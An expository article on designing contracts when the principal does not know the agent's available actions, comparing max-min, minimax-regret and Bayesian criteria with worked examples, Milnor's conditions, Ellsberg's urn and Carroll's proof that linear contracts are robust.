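# Worst-case, minimax-regret and Bayesian criteria for designing contracts when the agent's possible actions are unknown

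## The contracting problem and three rules for choosing a contract

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to produce output but cannot observe his effort. She sees only the result, which depends partly on what he did and partly on luck, so she ties his pay to it. Contract theory studies how she should do this. The standard examples are shareholders and managers, or landlords and tenant farmers. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) adds newer ones, including a brand that pays a social media influencer for a post, and a brand that pays an AI agent for what the marketing campaign it runs achieves instead of for the amount of text it generates.

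In the textbook treatment, the principal knows every action the agent could take. Without that knowledge, she cannot compute the best contract and needs some other rule for choosing one. She can pick the contract with the best worst-case payoff (the max-min criterion), the smallest worst-case regret (minimax regret), or the highest expected payoff under a probability distribution she specifies (the Bayesian criterion). These rules often lead to different contracts.

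### The parties, the contract and the order of moves

Most later work on unknown actions starts from the model in Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015). In this model, an action consists of a probability distribution over output and the cost the agent bears to produce that distribution. The model omits what the agent physically does, because only these two features of an action affect anyone's payoff.

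Suppose a marketing director hires an influencer, and output is the value of his post to her. The influencer has three possible actions, with numbers taken from an example by Dütting and colleagues. He can post nothing at cost 0, which yields 0. He can make a quick clip at cost 1, which yields 1 or 7 with equal probability. Or he can make a careful video at cost 2, which yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise.

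The agent's technology A is the full set of actions available to him. He knows all of A, but the principal is sure only of a part of it, the known actions A₀. For example, the director may have learned from past campaigns that this influencer makes quick clips and careful videos, but she does not know whether he can also buy fake views or persuade a more famous friend to appear.

A contract sets the agent's pay for each level of output. The director might pay 0 for a post worth 0, 1 for a post worth 1, and 3 for a post worth 7. She cannot pay for the care that goes into a video, because she never observes it. A linear contract pays the agent a constant share α of output, such as a quarter of the post's value. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen point out in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) that linear contracts are the most common form in practice and are easy to explain.

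Contracts must also satisfy limited liability, which means that pay never falls below zero. If the post flops, the influencer may earn nothing, but he does not owe the director money. Without this requirement, she could sell him the project for a fixed fee and let him keep all the output. Carroll notes that this would guarantee her the entire surplus (output minus cost) from the best of the known actions.

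The moves come in this order:

1. The principal offers a contract w.
2. The agent, who knows his technology A, chooses an action from it.
3. Chance draws the output y from that action's distribution.
4. The principal receives y − w(y), and the agent receives w(y) minus the cost of his action.

Both parties care only about their average payoffs, so the agent chooses the action with the highest expected pay minus cost. Under the contract that pays 0, 1 or 3, the quick clip earns the influencer 2 on average, or 1 after costs. The careful video earns him 2⅔ on average, but only ⅔ after costs. He therefore makes the quick clip, which has an average output of 4, and the director keeps 2 on average.

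She can do better by paying 3 for a post worth 7 and nothing otherwise. The clip and the video then each leave him 0.5. By convention, an indifferent agent takes the action that is better for the principal, so he makes the video and she keeps 3.5. No contract can earn her more here, and the best linear contract earns her 3.

These calculations assume that the list of actions is complete. Suppose the influencer can also recycle an old clip at no cost, which produces an output of 7 with probability 1/5 and nothing otherwise. Under the contract that seemed optimal, recycling earns him 0.6, more than the 0.5 he would otherwise earn, so he recycles and the director's payoff falls from 3.5 to 0.8.

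### Why the principal may not know the actions

Even a principal who knows every action available to the agent needs a lot of information to apply the classical theory. In the standard model, the optimal contract depends on likelihood ratios, which compare the probability of each output under the effort she wants with its probability under shirking. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, observes that real pay-for-performance contracts contain no such ratios, and that writing a contract with them would require exact probabilities for every output. Few employers know these probabilities even for jobs they know well, and they are less likely to know them for methods they have never seen.

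Agents may also have reason to hide actions from the principal. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) gives the examples of a software developer who hides a streamlined workflow while the client is scoping the project, and a sales representative who underperforms on purpose so that selling looks harder than it is. In the paper's model, the agent chooses which actions to reveal, and the principal then designs the best contract for that list as though it were complete. If she cannot verify costs, the agent can reveal only two actions, doing nothing and his most valuable action, and inflate the cost of the latter to equal its expected output. The contract that covers this cost leaves her with an expected profit of zero.

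The three rules are for a principal who suspects that her list is wrong and can at least describe what she is unsure about. Deng and Li's principal has no such suspicion. More generally, Manski (2026) says in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that a decision-maker must be able to list the possible states of the world, and that this list covers only "known unknowns". In the contracting problem, the list of states can be very long, since Carroll lets the true technology be any set of actions that contains A₀. But it excludes actions whose cost is negative, or at least below a floor that the principal knows, so the model does not suit an agent who might carry off all the output for himself.

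The principal can sometimes learn what agents can do by trial and error. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) studies a principal who has no prior over the unknown actions and watches how successive agents respond to her contracts. If the agents' technologies are unrelated, she learns nothing from earlier agents' choices about what the next one can do.

Not knowing which actions exist is different from ordinary risk about how a known action will turn out. The director does not know whether a careful video will succeed, but she knows the probability is five in six and can average over the outcomes. She may have no probability to assign to the existence of a costless recycled clip. This second condition is usually called ambiguity, meaning uncertainty for which the decision-maker has no single probability distribution she trusts.

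In Carroll's model, the principal assigns probabilities to the outcomes of a given action but not to the agent's possible technologies, a combination he calls a subtle assumption. He defends it by arguing that the risk in a given action comes from physical events, which may be fairly familiar, whereas whole technologies are too abstract for her to reason about in probabilities. He concedes that decision theorists' axioms for worst-case choice do not explain why she should lack probabilities for the technology in particular. His defence seems reasonable for a novel task, but it is weaker for a firm that has hired two hundred sales representatives and kept records, because it has something close to a distribution over what the next one can do.

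### The three rules

V(w, A) is the principal's expected payoff when she offers contract w and an agent with technology A chooses his best response. The technologies she considers possible form her ambiguity set.

The max-min criterion rates each contract by its guarantee, the lowest payoff it gives over that set, and selects the contract with the highest guarantee:

choose w to maximise [ the minimum over A of V(w, A) ]

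Economists often describe the minimum as the choice of an imagined player, nature, who sees the contract and then selects the technology that is worst for the principal. This is a way to do the calculation and doesn't assume that such an opponent exists.

For minimax regret she needs a benchmark, B(A), which is what she could have earned had she known the technology. Regret is the benchmark minus what her contract actually earns, and the rule selects the contract whose largest possible regret is smallest:

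choose w to minimise [ the maximum over A of B(A) − V(w, A) ]

The benchmark can vary. Manski compares each choice with the best choice available in the same state. In *Robust Capital Budgeting*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) study a company headquarters that funds a manager's project. They compare the headquarters' profit with what it would have earned if it had understood the project and chosen the investment itself. This benchmark is more demanding because an informed headquarters would not have to pay or accommodate the manager.

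The Bayesian criterion requires a prior, a probability p(A) for each technology, and selects the contract with the highest average payoff:

choose w to maximise [ the sum over A of p(A) × V(w, A) ]

With infinitely many technologies an integral replaces the sum.

The three rules can select different contracts, as this invented example shows. A firm is choosing whether to pay a new sales representative a commission of 10%, 30% or 50% of sales. The firm thinks he is one of three types, each of whom can also do nothing. An eager representative can sell 200 at a cost to himself of 10. A steady one can sell 170, also at cost 10. A reluctant one can sell 80 at cost 12, or 200 at cost 60. The reluctant representative does nothing at a 10% commission, sells 80 at 30%, and sells 200 at 50%. The firm's payoffs assume that each type chooses his best response to the commission. Regret in the table is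 the shortfall from the best of the three commissions for that type, and the average assigns each type a probability of one third.

| Commission | Eager | Steady | Reluctant | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 180 | 153 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 111 |
| 30% | 140 | 119 | 56 | 56 | 44 | 105 |
| 50% | 100 | 85 | 100 | 85 | 80 | 95 |

Max-min selects the 50% commission, which always earns the firm at least 85. Minimax regret selects 30%, which never earns the firm more than 44 less than the best available commission would. The 50% commission can earn 80 less than the best, because an eager representative would have worked for much less, and the 10% commission can earn 100 less, because a reluctant representative won't work for it. The Bayesian criterion selects 10%, since two types out of three will work for it.

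The three rules can disagree even without contrived numbers or a contract. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) considers an investor choosing among five stocks under three economic scenarios. Ranking the stocks by worst case, largest regret and equal-weight average gives a different choice each time.

The Bayesian choice depends on the prior. If the firm puts probability 60% on the reluctant type and splits the rest equally, the 50% commission has the highest average payoff, at 97. The max-min and minimax-regret choices don't depend on the prior, but they can depend on which types are on the list. If the list includes a fourth representative who cannot sell anything at any commission, every contract has a lowest payoff of zero, and max-min can no longer rank the contracts. The regrets stay the same, because no contract could have earned anything from that representative.

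Hu and colleagues face this difficulty because the headquarters in their model cannot rule out a completely unproductive project. Maximising worst-case profit would therefore mean never investing, however good the project might be, so they use regret instead. Carroll's contracting problem avoids the difficulty because the principal knows some of the agent's actions. An agent who certainly has one worthwhile action will not choose an option that leaves him worse off than that action would, and the principal can use this fact to derive a profit guarantee.

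### One known action, and perhaps others

Suppose the principal knows very little about the agent. He can do nothing, at no cost and with no output, or take a known action that yields output 100 at cost 4. Carroll shows that a linear contract can achieve the best possible guarantee, so the principal will offer one and only has to choose the share α.

If these were the agent's only actions, the principal's best contract would give him a 4% share. The known action leaves him 100α − 4, so this share just covers his cost. He is then indifferent between working and idling, breaks the tie in the principal's favor by working, and she keeps 96. No contract could earn her more, since he will not work for less than 4.

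But with a 4% share, he only breaks even on the known action. Suppose he also has a shortcut that yields output 10 at no cost. It pays him 0.4, so he takes it, and the principal's payoff drops from 96 to 9.6. With a 10% share, he would gain 6 from the known action and 1 from the shortcut, so he would choose the known action and she would keep 90.

The unknown action might also be a good one. Suppose it lets the agent produce 300 at a cost of 20. A 4% share would pay him only 12, so he wouldn't take the action. A 10% share would pay him 30, leaving him 10 after costs and her 270. But if he has no other actions, the larger share costs her 6 and gains her nothing. She has to choose a share without knowing which of these agents she faces.

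## What decision theory says for and against each rule

Decision theorists treat the choice of a share as a case of a general problem, in which a person knows what each option would pay in each possible state of the world but is not given the probabilities of the states. For the principal, the options are contracts and the states are technologies.

In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald applied the max-min criterion to the problem of an experimenter who must choose a procedure without knowing which probability distribution produced the data. He argued that a worst-case solution seems reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter" (quoted in Gilboa and Schmeidler, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, 1986).

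Critics soon found examples in which the criterion seems too cautious. Suppose one option pays 0 in one state and 100 in the other, and another pays 1 in both. Max-min selects the sure 1, and would still do so if the 100 were a million. In 1951 Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret as an improvement. The gamble can fall short of the best option by at most 1 and the sure payment by as much as 99, so minimax regret selects the gamble. Savage also did much to establish the Bayesian criterion, by setting out axioms that lead to it in the first edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

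### Milnor's conditions

Almost any rule looks foolish in some example, so comparing rules by example doesn't settle much. The mathematician John Milnor instead listed conditions that a reasonable rule might meet and worked out which rules meet them in *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND memorandum published in 1954.

Seven of his ten conditions do not count against any of the rules considered here. A rule should rank all the options consistently, ignore the labels on options and states, and prefer an option that pays more in every state. Changing the unit or zero point of the payoffs should not affect the ranking, and the ranking should not reverse in the limit of a series of small changes to the payoffs. If two options are equally good, an even mixture of them should be no worse. Adding an option that is no better than an existing one in any state should not change the ranking of the others.

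The rules differ on the remaining three. Milnor's version of the Bayesian criterion gives every state the same probability, because unequal probabilities would make the choice depend on how the states are labeled.

| Condition | Max-min | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New option: adding any option leaves the ranking of the old ones unchanged | keeps | breaks | keeps |
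| Windfall: adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state leaves the ranking unchanged | breaks | keeps | keeps |
| Split state: dividing a state into two with identical payoffs leaves the ranking unchanged | keeps | keeps | breaks |

No rule satisfies all ten conditions. Milnor proved that the only rule that ranks options consistently, ignores labels, respects dominance, and meets the new-option and windfall conditions is the equal-probability rule, which violates the split-state condition. A principal therefore has to decide which violation she minds least. A small contracting example makes the violations easier to judge.

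Suppose the agent can idle or produce 100 at cost 4, and the principal thinks he is either plain, with no other actions, or versatile, also able to produce 150 at cost 15 or 300 at cost 80. At a 10% share of output, the versatile agent produces 100. At 30% he produces 150, which leaves him 30 after costs instead of 26. At 60% he produces 300. The principal's payoffs follow, along with each share's largest regret relative to the best share on the list.

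| Share | Plain agent | Versatile agent | Largest regret if only 10% and 30% are on the list | Largest regret if 60% is also on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 15 | 30 |
| 30% | 70 | 105 | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 40 | 120 | | 50 |

With only 10% and 30% on the list, minimax regret selects 10%. Adding 60% makes it select 30%. The principal doesn't choose the 60% share, but adding it raises the best attainable payoff from a versatile agent from 105 to 120. The 10% share then has a regret of 30 with that agent, while the largest regret of the 30% share is still 20, with a plain agent.

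This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If company policy capped shares at 50%, the principal would switch from 30% to 10%, even though the cap allows both. Her switch would make more sense if she could learn something about the agent from the presence of the 60% share, perhaps because a rival firm had started offering it to versatile workers. But then she would have new evidence about the state, which she could use under any rule.

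She can avoid the problem by measuring regret against a benchmark that does not depend on the list of contracts, such as the whole surplus from the agent's best action. That surplus is 96 for the plain agent and 220 for the versatile one. The largest regrets are then 130 at a 10% share, 115 at 30% and 100 at 60%, whichever shares are on the list. The ranking no longer changes with the list, but 60% now comes first and 10% last, so the result depends on which benchmark she chooses.

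Minimax regret is protected against some irrelevant options. Gulko and Leung (2015), in *Maximin Safety*, point out that a dominated option, one that is worse than another option in every state, cannot change the regret of choosing any other option, because it never sets the best payoff. In an experiment they describe, 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over six dollars. When the experimenters added an ugly pen to the offer, 46% of another 115 people chose the good one. Minimax regret cannot explain this result, so people's responses to irrelevant options lend it little support.

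Max-min violates the windfall condition. Suppose a government grant pays the principal 50 if the agent is plain, whichever contract she has offered. The 10% share now earns her 140 from a plain agent and 90 from a versatile one, the 30% share earns 120 and 105, and the 60% share earns 90 and 120. Max-min selected 10% before the grant and now selects 30%. The grant does not change what she gains or loses by switching contracts, so her regrets stay the same. A defender of max-min can reply that the grant has changed which agent she should worry about. That reply has some force if a low total payoff would ruin her, but much less if she is a large firm with hundreds of agents.

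Assigning equal probabilities to the states violates the split-state condition. If the plain and versatile agents are equally likely, the three shares earn 90, 87.5 and 80 on average, and the principal picks 10%. If she then divides the versatile agent into three types according to where they learned their methods, and treats all four states as equally likely, the averages become 90, 96.25 and 100. She now picks 60%, even though nothing relevant to her payoff has changed. This problem is especially serious when the states are technologies, because infinitely many sets of actions contain the known ones and there is no natural way to count them.

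A principal with a considered prior does not have this problem. If she thinks the agent is versatile with probability one half, the three kinds of versatile agent share that half, so her averages stay the same. She gives up the condition about labels, which she should be happy to do if she has reason to think some states are more likely than others. But she needs an argument that she should have such probabilities at all.

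### Savage's case for a single prior

Savage derives probabilities from choices. If someone would rather win a prize if one event happens than if another does, he infers that she thinks the first event is more likely. If her choices between such bets are consistent enough, he can infer her probabilities from them, even for events with no statistical record.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg explains Savage's main requirements. The contract designer must rank all her options consistently and reject dominated ones. Which event she prefers to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Her choices must also obey the sure-thing principle, on which much of the argument depends. If two options pay the same amount in some state, that amount must not affect her choice between them.

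Suppose two contracts earn the principal the same amount from a plain agent. If she knew the agent was plain, she would have no reason to prefer either contract. If she knew he was not, she would compare the contracts on the other technologies alone. So it seems she should ignore the plain agent when she doesn't know which agent she has. Savage wrote that no other such principle, except possibly that of a consistent ranking, "finds such ready acceptance".

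Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet these conditions, along with a few technical requirements, acts as if she were maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution over states. Bayesians call this coherence. If someone's choices violate the conditions, there is no prior under which all of them maximise expected utility.

The theorem does not determine which prior she should hold. A principal can be coherent whether she is certain that every agent can produce 300 at no cost or certain that no agent can. Savage's axioms rule out inconsistency between her choices, but she can satisfy them and still forecast badly.

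### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg challenged the sure-thing principle with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you choose between bets that pay as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
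| IV: on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. They know that bet I wins with probability one third and bet IV with probability two thirds, while the chances of winning the other two bets depend on the unknown mix.

No single prior fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. Preferring I to II means r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III means b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r. Changing the prizes or the utility of money does not remove the contradiction, because it concerns only the probabilities.

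The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, bets I and II pay the same as each other, and so do III and IV. If it is any other color, I pays the same as III, and II pays the same as IV. The principle therefore implies that anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He asked colleagues and others about hypothetical bets under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he cites a similar experiment by John Chipman as support. He was impressed that many people kept their choices after he had explained the conflict with the axioms. Some, such as Paul Samuelson, sided with the axioms, but others did not, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him.

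The urn example shows that thoughtful people can reject the sure-thing principle in a particular case, though not that they are right to do so. Savage's argument for the principle rested partly on the claim that people accept it on reflection, and the example weakens that claim.

A worst-case rule, max-min over states, does not explain these people's choices, because all four bets pay $0 in the worst state and the rule ranks them equally. Minimax regret does not explain them either, because the largest regret is $100 for both bets in each pair. Ellsberg's explanation is that these rules suit complete ignorance, whereas people facing the urn know that red has probability one third and that black has a probability somewhere between zero and two thirds. He called the quality of such information ambiguity, and said it depends on the information's amount, its reliability and how far different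 sources agree. He expected to find ambiguity in the results of research and development and in the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

### The worst case over a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this idea into a decision rule. The chooser has a set of priors, C, and rates each option by its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set. For a principal who cares about average payoffs, the rule is:

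choose w to maximise [ the minimum over priors p in C of the sum over A of p(A) × V(w, A) ]

Ranking bets by their lowest expected winnings over a set C of distributions fits the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. Each bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is a winning color: red for bet I, black for bet II, red or yellow for bet III, and black or yellow for bet IV. Let C contain every distribution that gives red a probability of one third and divides the other two thirds between black and yellow. The lowest expected winnings are then $33.33 for bet I, $0 for bet II, $33.33 for bet III and $66.67 for bet IV, so the rule ranks bet I above bet II and bet IV above bet III.

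Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem gives axioms for this rule. In their framework, each state leads to a lottery with known probabilities, but the states themselves have no given probabilities. Four of the axioms are familiar: the chooser ranks all options consistently, her ranking has no sudden jumps, she never prefers an option whose result is worse in every state, and she is not indifferent among all the options. The two distinctive axioms are uncertainty aversion and certainty independence.

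The uncertainty aversion axiom says that a person who is indifferent between two bets must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on yellow. A mixture of the two pays $100 with probability one half if the ball is black, and likewise if it is yellow, so she wins with probability one third however many of the 60 balls are black. The mixing happens separately in each state, after the draw. Wolitzky (2016), in *Mechanism design with maxmin agents*, stresses that the axiom does not imply that she gains from tossing a coin before the draw to pick a bet, although Howard Raiffa had argued that such a toss would remove the ambiguity.

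Certainty independence is a weaker form of the standard independence axiom. Under the standard axiom, if you prefer f to g, you must also prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, whatever h is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h gives the same result in every state.

The urn example shows why they weakened independence. Someone who is indifferent between the bets on black and yellow could mix each with the bet on yellow. The black bet then becomes the hedge just described, with a known one-third chance of winning, while the yellow bet stays the same. Ordinary independence would require her to be indifferent between these results, although only the hedge removes the ambiguity. Mixing each bet with a sure $50 hedges neither, so it gives her no similar reason to change her ranking.

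The proof constructs C from the chooser's preferences:

1. Options with the same result in every state involve no ambiguity, so ordinary expected-utility theory assigns utilities to their results.
2. Every other option is exactly as good as some constant option, and takes that option's utility as its value.
3. Certainty independence implies that adding a fixed amount of utility in every state raises an option's value by that amount. Together with uncertainty aversion, it also implies that an even mixture is worth at least the average of its two parts.
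4. A separation theorem from geometry then gives each option a probability distribution under which its expected utility equals its value. Under the same distribution, no other option's expected utility is below that option's own value.
5. C is the smallest closed and convex set that contains these distributions, and the value of every option is its lowest expected utility over C.

The size of C determines how cautious the rule is. If C contains one prior, the rule is the Bayesian criterion. If C contains every distribution over the states, the rule is max-min over states, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst state. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer their axioms as support for Wald's criterion. In Wald's problem, each state is a probability distribution over the data, so the set of states can serve as C.

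The principal's choice of contract can depend on whether she applies max-min to a set of states or a set of priors. In the earlier example, the agent may have a free shortcut that yields 10. A 4% share earns the principal 96 without the shortcut and 9.6 with it, and a 10% share earns her 90 either way. Max-min over the two technologies selects 10%, however unlikely the shortcut is. But if she is confident that the shortcut's probability is between 1% and 5%, and applies max-min to that set of priors, her lowest expected payoff from the 4% share is 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 9.6, or about 91.7, so she offers 4%. She switches to 10% only if her range includes probabilities above about 6.9%.

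Minimax regret resolves the conflict with independence differently, by keeping the ordinary axiom but letting the ranking depend on the list of options. *Statistical Decisions under Ambiguity* (Stoye, 2011) characterises the main rules within one framework and finds that ordinary independence is the axiom that separates minimax regret from max-min. Minimax regret satisfies it because, if you mix every option on the list half and half with the same h, each option's payoff and the best attainable payoff in each state contain the same half of h. That half cancels when you take the difference, so every regret halves and the ranking stays the same.

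In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), Stoye uses this dependence on rejected options to detect ambiguity. If someone minimises her expected regret under a single prior, the expected benchmark is the same for every option, so she picks the option with the highest expected payoff, and adding an option she rejects doesn't change her choice. With several priors, the prior that gives the largest expected regret can differ between options, so adding a rejected option can change her choice among the others. An observer who saw such a change could infer that she has no single prior.

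### Whether rationality requires a prior

A Bayesian can accept Ellsberg's finding that many people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, and still call this a mistake, just as people's errors in arithmetic are no reason to revise arithmetic. Critics of ambiguity aversion add that it may lead a person to abandon her own plan when she learns more.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, writing later with Andrew Postlewaite, replied that rationality need not require a prior. In their view, a rational belief needs reasons behind it, not just consistency with other beliefs. When the evidence does not favour one distribution over the others, a person who adopts one anyway will make consistent choices but be unable to justify them.

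The contracting problem gives this reply some weight. Suppose the principal's only doubt is whether the agent can produce 300 at cost 20. A 4% share earns her 96 regardless, while a 10% share earns her 270 if he can and 90 if he can't. The 4% share has the higher average payoff if she gives the ability a probability of 2%, but the 10% share does if she gives it 5%. She can arrive at a probability with Savage's method by answering enough questions about bets, but she may have no reason to choose 5% over 2%.

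Wolitzky quotes Gilboa's suggestion that economists try the set-of-priors rule when a Bayesian result depends crucially on one prior that everyone shares, especially when terms in the proof cancel too neatly. A similar doubt can be raised about the classical optimal contract, which depends on likelihood ratios.

The argument does not favour max-min in particular, because a principal who cannot justify one prior may also struggle to justify the boundaries of a set of priors. If she can't say whether the probability that the agent has some ability is 2% or 5%, she may not be able to say whether the upper limit on that probability should be 5% or 10%. A set still lets her express that she is unsure, and in some cases every reasonable boundary leads to the same contract.

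### What the axioms leave open

By the Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem, if the principal's preferences meet the axioms, some set of priors C represents them, but the axioms do not determine which priors C contains. Two principals with the same evidence can therefore have different sets and offer different contracts while both satisfying every axiom. In the shortcut example, a principal who allows a probability of at most 5% offers 4%, and one who allows up to 10% offers 10%.

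In Gilboa and Schmeidler's terms, Carroll chooses the most cautious set of priors C, which contains every distribution over the technologies that include the known actions. The axioms permit this set, but they also permit a much smaller one whose distributions give far-fetched technologies little or no weight.

The axioms also don't explain why Carroll's principal has probabilities for output but none for technologies, as Carroll concedes. Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework assumes that kind of division, since it starts with lotteries with known probabilities and states with unknown ones. Carroll fits his model to it by treating output as the lottery and technology as the state. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren derived the set-of-priors rule without building lotteries into the options. Their derivation therefore doesn't assume the division, but it also doesn't explain why a principal's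 priors would agree about output and disagree about technology.

She might also doubt the output probabilities. Perhaps the known action yields 100 on average in the firm's records but would yield 80 with this agent. The online text *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* separates ambiguity about which of several statistical models is right from the worry that all of them are somewhat wrong. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, allows for both. He starts with every possible prior over the models, then widens the set to include distributions close to those the models predict. The resulting rule uses the least favourable prior and gives extra weight to large losses.

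Carroll's principal doesn't know every action the agent can take, but has no doubts about the probabilities of outcomes under the known actions. Carroll defends this division by arguing that physical risks are more familiar than whole technologies, which is truer of some jobs than others. A farm owner may have decades of harvest records and no idea what a new tenant can do. But a software firm may know its contractors' methods well and have little idea how often a new kind of product will sell.

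## Designing for the worst set of actions the agent might have

Carroll's principal knows that the agent can idle or produce 100 at cost 4, but not what else he can do. Since he will only take an unknown action if it leaves him at least as well off as the known ones, and a linear contract ties his payoff to hers, she can choose a contract in four steps:

1. List the known actions.
2. Work out the most the agent can earn from them under a given contract, after costs. This is his secured payoff.
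3. Convert his secured payoff into a floor under her own.
4. Choose the contract with the highest floor.

### The guarantee of a linear contract

Suppose the principal offers the agent a 20% share. The known action pays him 20 and costs him 4, so he will end up with at least 16 after costs, whatever other actions he has. Because costs are never negative, his average pay must also be at least 16. The principal keeps 4 for every 1 she pays him, so she keeps at least 64 on average.

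The same reasoning applies to any share α above zero. She keeps (1 − α)/α for every 1 she pays, so:

guarantee = ((1 − α)/α) × the agent's secured payoff

A 20% share guarantees her at least 64. She cannot count on more, because the agent might also be able to produce 80 at no cost. That action would pay him 16, the same as he earns from the known action after costs. If its output were even slightly above 80, he would prefer it, and she would keep barely more than 64. This is the worst case for her at this share, because he would not choose a costless action with a lower output, and an action with a positive cost would need a higher output for him to choose it.

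If a costless action yields exactly 80, the agent is indifferent between it and the known action. By Carroll's convention he then takes the known action, so the principal's payoff can come arbitrarily close to 64 without reaching it. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that an indifferent agent takes the action that is worse for the principal. The costless action then leaves her exactly 64, but the best guarantee is the same under both conventions.

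The principal may earn much more than the guarantee. If the agent has no other actions, she keeps 80. If he can also produce 300 at cost 20, he does so, and she keeps 240.

### Choosing the share

The table applies the formula to several shares.

| Share | Agent's secured payoff | Principal's guarantee | Her payoff if the agent has no other actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 8% | 4 | 46 | 92 |
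| 10% | 6 | 54 | 90 |
| 20% | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| 30% | 26 | 60.7 | 70 |
| 50% | 46 | 46 | 50 |

A 4% share guarantees the principal nothing, because the agent will prefer any costless action with a little output to the known one. At 8%, he will prefer a costless action only if its output is above 50. At 50%, its output must be above 92, but the principal then gives away half the output. The 8% and 50% shares both guarantee her 46.

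To find the best share, write Y for the known action's expected output and c for its cost. The agent's secured payoff is αY − c, so the guarantee is:

((1 − α)/α) × (αY − c) = Y + c − (αY + c/α)

The principal wants the sum in the last bracket to be as small as possible. Its two terms always multiply to Yc, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting αY equal to c/α gives:

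best share = √(c/Y)

best guarantee = (√Y − √c)²

With Y = 100 and c = 4, the best share is 0.20 and the guarantee is (10 − 2)² = 64. In *Robust Incentives for Effort*, a short account of the theory, Carroll shows that offering a one-third share to an agent who can produce 90 at cost 10 guarantees the principal 40. By the formula, this is also the best share to offer that agent.

If the principal knows several actions, she sets the share for the one with the largest √Y − √c, which need not be the one with the largest surplus. Suppose she learns that the agent, who can produce 100 at cost 4, can also produce 200 at cost 40, for a surplus of 160 instead of 96. If she were sure he had no other actions, she could offer 36%, which is just enough to make him choose the new action, and keep 128. But if he might have others, 36% guarantees her only about 57, and the best share for the new action,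 about 45%, guarantees about 61. A 20% share guarantees 64, so the max-min principal still offers 20%, and the agent keeps producing 100 unless he has another action he prefers.

### Why no other contract does better

Other kinds of contract also give guarantees. Suppose output can be 0, 100 or 200, and the known action yields these with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The principal could pay a bonus of 20 whenever output is at least 100. The agent then earns 15 on average from the known action. If he has no other actions, the principal keeps 85 on average, compared with 80 if she gave him a 20% share of output.

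However, the agent's secured payoff is now only 11, which he could also earn from a costless action that yields 100 with probability 0.55 and nothing otherwise. That action would leave the principal with 0.55 × 80 = 44, so the bonus guarantees her 20 less than the linear contract.

Carroll proved that for any contract the principal considers, some linear contract has at least as good a guarantee. Kambhampati and colleagues give a short proof using linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Take any contract w, and let U be the agent's secured payoff under it.

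1. **Nature's problem.** Only the action the agent finally takes affects the principal, so nature needs to add at most one action. It chooses a cost and a probability for each output level to make her expected payoff as low as possible. The agent must earn at least U from the action, or he would not take it.

2. **The dual problem.** Every linear minimisation problem has a partner, called its dual, which is a maximisation problem. Under conditions that hold here, the two have the same optimal value. In this case the dual is to choose two numbers, λ (at least zero) and μ, that make λU + μ as large as possible, subject to

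   y − w(y) ≥ λw(y) + μ for every output y.

At each output, the principal keeps at least λ times what she pays, plus μ. The agent's average pay is at least U, so the principal keeps at least λU + μ on average. Since the two problems have the same value, the best λ and μ make this bound equal to the guarantee of w.

3. **A straight line.** Now raise the pay at each output until the constraint holds with equality. The new contract pays (y − μ)/(1 + λ), which is a straight line in output. It never pays less than w, so it respects limited liability and the agent's secured payoff is at least U. The same λ and μ still satisfy the constraints, so the new guarantee is at least λU + μ, the guarantee of w.

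4. **No fixed payment.** The new contract may pay something even when output is zero. The agent gets this amount whatever he does, so removing it does not change his choice, and it saves the principal money. What is left is a linear contract with share 1/(1 + λ).

For the bonus of 20, the best λ is 4 and the best μ is 0. The principal pays 20 whether output is 100 or 200, and keeps 80 or 180 respectively, so she always keeps at least four times what she pays. Step 3 raises the pay for an output of 200 from 20 to 40, which turns the bonus into a 20% share. She now pays 5 more on average under the known action, but the agent's secured payoff also rises by 5. Each unit of that payoff adds 4 to her guarantee, which rises from 44 to 64.

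A nonlinear contract sometimes does as well as the best linear one. If the known action always yielded 100, the bonus of 20 would give the agent a secured payoff of 16 and guarantee the principal 64, the same as the best linear contract. Carroll shows that only linear contracts are optimal if every known action, apart from idling, gives each possible output a positive probability.

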